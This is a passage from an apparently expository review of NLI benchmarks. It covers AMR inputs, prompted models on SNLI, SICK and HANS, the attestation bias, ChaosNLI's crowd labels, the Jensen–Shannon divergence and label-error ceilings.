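If shared words distract models, giving them the meaning in another form might help. In 2025, Min and colleagues tried this with Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), a graph of who did what to whom that is meant to be the same for sentences that differ only in wording. They used an automatic parser to produce a graph for each premise and hypothesis.

| Input to GPT-4o, without examples | MultiNLI matched | HANS |
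|---|---|---|
| Sentences only | 91% | 82% |
| Sentences and graphs | 75% | 87% |
| Graphs only | 68% | 70% |

The graphs raised accuracy on HANS by five points and lowered it on MultiNLI by 16. Min and colleagues traced both changes to the same cause. Two sentences with the same meaning often get rather different graphs, and GPT-4o treated those differences as reasons to reject the hypothesis. Rejecting more hypotheses helps on HANS, where the words always overlap and the usual mistake is to accept too much, but it mostly does harm on MultiNLI. The same trade-off made some training objectives look better on HANS than they were.

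Fine-tuning BERT with the graphs didn't help either. HANS accuracy was 52% with sentences alone, 47% with the graphs added as text and 49% with a separate network to read them.

A single prompted score is also weak evidence of how well a model does. GPT-4o's 91% on MultiNLI is over seven points higher than the 83.6% that Negru and colleagues got from it on the same dataset. The wording of the prompt, the version of the model and the choice of test pairs could all contribute to the difference.

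### Prompted models on SNLI and SICK

Fine-tuned models that did well on SNLI did very poorly on SICK. Small prompted models can do better on SICK than on SNLI. In *Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference*, Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez (2026) tested six such models as a baseline for a method that adds facts about word relations. They averaged each score over ten samples of 600 pairs, with 200 pairs per label.

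| Model | SNLI | SICK |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 73.6% | 85.5% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 65.3% | 76.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | 63.1% | 80.5% |
| Llama 3.2 | 61.5% | 67.0% |
| Phi-3 medium | 87.4% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3 | 76.3% | 83.4% |

Five of the six do better on SICK, by 5 to 17 points, which fits the idea that training on SNLI is part of the problem. The exception is Phi-3 medium, whose SNLI score is 11 points above the next best and whose SICK score is the second lowest. This pattern suggests that it was trained on SNLI, but that is only a guess because Microsoft's training data isn't public.

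These SICK scores are much higher than the 60.4% that Negru and colleagues reported for GPT-4o, but the samples differ. About 57% of SICK's test pairs are neutral, compared with a third of the pairs here, and the typical mistake is to label neutral pairs as contradictions. If GPT-4o made all its mistakes on neutral pairs, it would score about 77% on a balanced sample, which would close much, but not all, of the gap to Gemma 2.

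### Judging the hypothesis by whether it is true

A prompted model hasn't learned MultiNLI's artefacts by fine-tuning, but pretraining can still let it answer without using the premise, by recognising the hypothesis as a true statement. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) calls this the attestation bias.

One study used pairs from the Levy/Holt dataset, in which the premise and hypothesis share the same two names or nouns but differ in the verb phrase. The researchers first asked each model whether the hypothesis alone was true, false or unknown. Then they replaced the premise's verb phrase with a random one. For example, one hypothesis was that George Bush is a politician from Texas, and its premise changed from "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" to "George Bush resided in Texas". The hypothesis is still true, but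 it no longer follows from the premise. In a manual check, 87% of the altered pairs were clearly not entailments, and about 10% were still entailments by accident.

LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B were respectively 1.9, 2.2 and 2.0 times as likely to wrongly answer "entailment" when they had labeled the hypothesis true. LLaMA and PaLM were only pretrained, so instruction tuning can't be the source of the bias. Telling the models to ignore prior knowledge made little difference.

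Changing the names gives stronger evidence, because it doesn't change the correct label. If India exports tons of rice, then India exports rice, and the same is true of any other country and food. But when well-known names from the news replaced the originals, GPT-3.5 recognised only 55% of the entailments, down from 92%. With obscure names it recognised 67%. McKenna and colleagues concluded that models use names to retrieve memorised information, and that having memorised a lot about a name interferes with reasoning about a new claim. GPT-3.5's "entailment" answers were slightly more reliable after the change, so part of the drop came from the model giving that answer less readily.

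To measure how much the bias hurts performance, they split the original pairs by whether the bias would give the right answer. The scores below are scaled so that random guessing gets 0 and a perfect model gets 100.

| Model | Levy/Holt, bias helps | Levy/Holt, bias misleads | RTE-1, bias helps | RTE-1, bias misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 62.1 | 37.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 84.6 | 47.5 |
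| PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 87.1 | 83.4 |

The losses are very large on Levy/Holt but smaller on RTE-1, the data from the first entailment challenge, where PaLM lost less than four points. Levy/Holt may be the worst case, since the two sentences in each pair are short and differ only in the verb phrase.

A second, weaker bias is to predict entailment when the premise has a rarer verb than the hypothesis. Such pairs often are entailments, as with "sprint" and "run", because rare expressions tend to be specific and common ones general. But with names replaced by labels such as "location X", the three models were also 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to accept a false entailment when the premise had the rarer verb.

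Later papers accept the attestation bias as real. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) likens it to the hypothesis-only baseline but notes that it comes from pretraining rather than from the habits of people who wrote a dataset. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites it in a study of models that take a shortcut even when they have the relevant facts. These papers cite the finding rather than replicate it, so an independent repeat of the original experiment on current models would be valuable. McKenna and colleagues did see similar errors from GPT-4.

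They didn't test MultiNLI, HANS or ANLI, but the bias toward known facts should matter much more on some of these sets than on others. It can't explain errors on HANS, because there are no known facts about whether an unnamed lawyer danced. The people and dogs in SNLI's captions are also anonymous. ANLI's writers worked largely from Wikipedia, on real people, films and places, so a model could go wrong there by relying on facts it learned in training instead of the premise.

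### One hundred opinions on each pair

Each gold label in SNLI and MultiNLI comes from five votes, so a pair on which three people agreed counts as much as a unanimous one. In 2020 Yixin Nie, Xiang Zhou and Mohit Bansal released ChaosNLI, which adds 100 new judgements for each of roughly 1,500 SNLI pairs and 1,500 MultiNLI pairs. They chose pairs on which the original annotators had disagreed.

The majority of the 100 people disagreed with the gold label on 32% of the MultiNLI pairs and 25% of the SNLI pairs. A model that always agreed with the majority would therefore score 68% on MultiNLI and 75% on SNLI against the gold labels. The table shows how Madaan and colleagues' models did on the MultiNLI pairs against the gold labels and against the majority labels.

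| Model | Original labels | Majority of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 49.5% | 51.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 57.7% | 67.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 64.0% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 50.0% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 54.0% | 51.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 60.2% | 67.0% |

With the new labels, the average rises from 55.9% to 60.0%, and the three strongest models gain the most, between 5.6 and 9.9 points. On SNLI the average hardly changes, although the largest Llama model gains 2.7 points. So better models agree with a large crowd more than their official scores suggest, but they still differ from the crowd's majority label on about 30% of these pairs.

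The largest model's accuracy also closely tracks human agreement. It is often near the maximum on examples where almost everyone chose the same label, and it falls steadily as the votes spread out. This pattern is weak in the smallest Llama model because it also gets many of the clear cases wrong.

### Forty mistakes by the largest model

Madaan and colleagues turned to ChaosNLI after reading 40 MultiNLI pairs that Llama 3.1 405B got wrong. They judged that every pair left at least some room for interpretation. The table shows two of these pairs, and a third for which the model's answer matched the official label.

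| Premise | Hypothesis | Votes for entailment, neutral, contradiction | Gold label | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You could annex Cuba, but they wouldn't like it | Annexing Cuba is a great idea | 0, 31, 69 | Contradiction | Neutral |
| I thought working on Liddy's campaign would be better than working on Bob's | I thought I would like working on Liddy's campaign the best | 66, 32, 2 | Neutral | Entailment |
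| Sorry but that's how it is | This is how things are and there are no apologies about it | 48, 12, 40 | Contradiction | Contradiction |

In the Liddy pair, the model gave the same answer as two-thirds of the new annotators but was marked wrong. One could defend the official label, since there may have been a third campaign that the speaker liked even more. In the last pair, the model was marked correct for an answer that most people rejected.

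I think the result is plausible but weaker than it sounds. Even if the 40 pairs were a random sample of the errors, plain mistakes could make up to about 7% of all the errors and still not appear among the 40. The printed examples come from ChaosNLI, and if the rest did too, the researchers were reading pairs already known to divide people. "Some room for interpretation" is also an easy standard to meet in a dataset where annotators often disagree. A fairer check would include pairs that the model got right and hide its answers from the people judging them.

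### Comparing a model's doubts with people's

If 69 people in 100 choose contradiction and 31 choose neutral, a single label leaves out something real about the pair. One alternative is to compare the whole spread of votes with the probabilities that a model gives the three labels. Madaan and colleagues did this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For human shares P and model probabilities Q, let M be the average of the two, so mⱼ = (pⱼ + qⱼ)/2 for each label j. Then

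JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σⱼ pⱼ log₂(pⱼ/mⱼ) + ½ Σⱼ qⱼ log₂(qⱼ/mⱼ)

where a label with zero probability adds nothing to its sum. The result is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no label in common. (Some papers report its square root instead, which gives larger numbers.)

Take the Cuba pair, and three imaginary models that all rule out entailment.

| Model's probabilities | Is its top label the gold label? | Divergence from the 100 votes |
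|---|---|---|
| Neutral 40%, contradiction 60% | Yes | 0.006 |
| Neutral 0%, contradiction 100% | Yes | 0.18 |
| Neutral 80%, contradiction 20% | No | 0.18 |

The model that is certain of the official answer has about the same divergence from the human votes as the model that gets the answer wrong. The certain model also has the same accuracy as the first model, since both give the official answer.

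All six models matched the human votes more closely than BERT or a chance distribution did, but much less closely than two separate groups of people match each other. Larger models came closer, and divergence from the human votes fell steadily during pretraining. Nie, Zhou and Bansal had found no such benefit from size in the previous generation of models.

A model's 31% probability of neutral could be a forecast that 31% of people would choose it, or just the model's uncertainty about a pair on which people all agree. The divergence between the model's probabilities and the vote shares can't distinguish these two cases. It still suggests caution about replacing a panel of annotators with a panel of language models, a practical consequence that Madaan and colleagues mention.

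### Error or honest disagreement?

A gold label can be doubtful because an annotator made a mistake or because the pair has two defensible readings. Changing the label fixes a mistake, but it only hides the disagreement when both readings are defensible. Leon Weber-Genzel and colleagues built the 2024 dataset *VariErr NLI* to separate annotation errors from legitimate variation. Vote counts alone can't separate them, since a lone dissenter may be careless or may be the only person who read the sentence properly.

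Some of ANLI's labels show both problems. Miralles-González and colleagues printed seven random third-round examples on which their largest model had changed its answer after reinforcement learning. They disputed the official label for at least four.

- A guide to dyeing roses lists a dethorning tool as optional. The hypothesis is that the tool isn't needed, and the gold label is entailment. The researchers prefer neutral, though many readers would surely accept the inference.
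- Prosecutors plan to charge a ferry captain with manslaughter. The hypothesis is that he is a suspected murderer, and the gold label is again entailment. Manslaughter and murder are different crimes, so this looks like an error.
- A news report dated January 29 mentions a Swiss company. The hypothesis is that the company was "born Jan 29", and the gold label is contradiction, although the report doesn't give a founding date.
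- A short biography describes a painter. The hypothesis is that he played baseball, and the gold label is contradiction, although painters can play baseball.

In the first three cases, training changed the model's answer from the one the researchers prefer to the disputed official label. Only in the painter example did it change from the official label to the researchers' answer. Seven examples are too few to show how common this is, but some of the gain on ANLI may have come from learning its annotators' looser standards rather than from better reasoning.

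These examples also exaggerate how bad ANLI's labels are. A model is most likely to change its answer on a borderline pair, so the pairs where its answer changes have a higher share of doubtful labels than the dataset as a whole. The linguist who re-annotated ANLI's development sets disagreed with only 2.2% of the labels in round 3.

### How high could a score go?

ChaosNLI gives a rough ceiling on accuracy for MultiNLI and SNLI. If the crowd overturned 32% of about 1,500 MultiNLI labels, it changed about 480, or 5% of the 9,815 in the matched development set. For SNLI the figure is about 4%. The crowd would presumably overturn a few of the remaining labels too, so a model that always gave the majority's answer would score at most about 95% on MultiNLI and 96% on SNLI.

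| Test set | What is known about the labels | Approximate ceiling | Best prompted score above |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 100 people overturn at least 4% | 96% | 87% (Phi-3 medium, balanced sample) |
| MultiNLI matched | 100 people overturn at least 5% | 95% | 91% (GPT-4o) |
| SICK | Corrected labels differ for 12% | 88% | 86% (Gemma 2, balanced sample) |
| HANS | Linguists agree with 97% | 97% | 88% (Qwen2.5, 32 billion) |
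| ANLI | An expert disputes 2% to 3% | 97% to 98% | 80%, 71% and 66% by round (Qwen2.5, 32 billion) |

GPT-4o's error on MultiNLI is 9%, and overturned labels could account for about half of it. In many of the other errors, the model probably gave a defensible minority answer. On HANS and ANLI, bad labels can explain only a small part of the error. The Qwen model gets 34% of ANLI's third round wrong, more than ten times the share of labels that the expert disputed.

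A model can exceed any of these ceilings by learning to predict the official labels even where they are odd. RoBERTa scored 90.6% on SICK after training on it, above the 88% that a model following the corrected labels would get. A fine-tuned model that passed 95% on MultiNLI would probably also have learned the odd labels, and would agree less with a large group of readers than a model that scored slightly lower.
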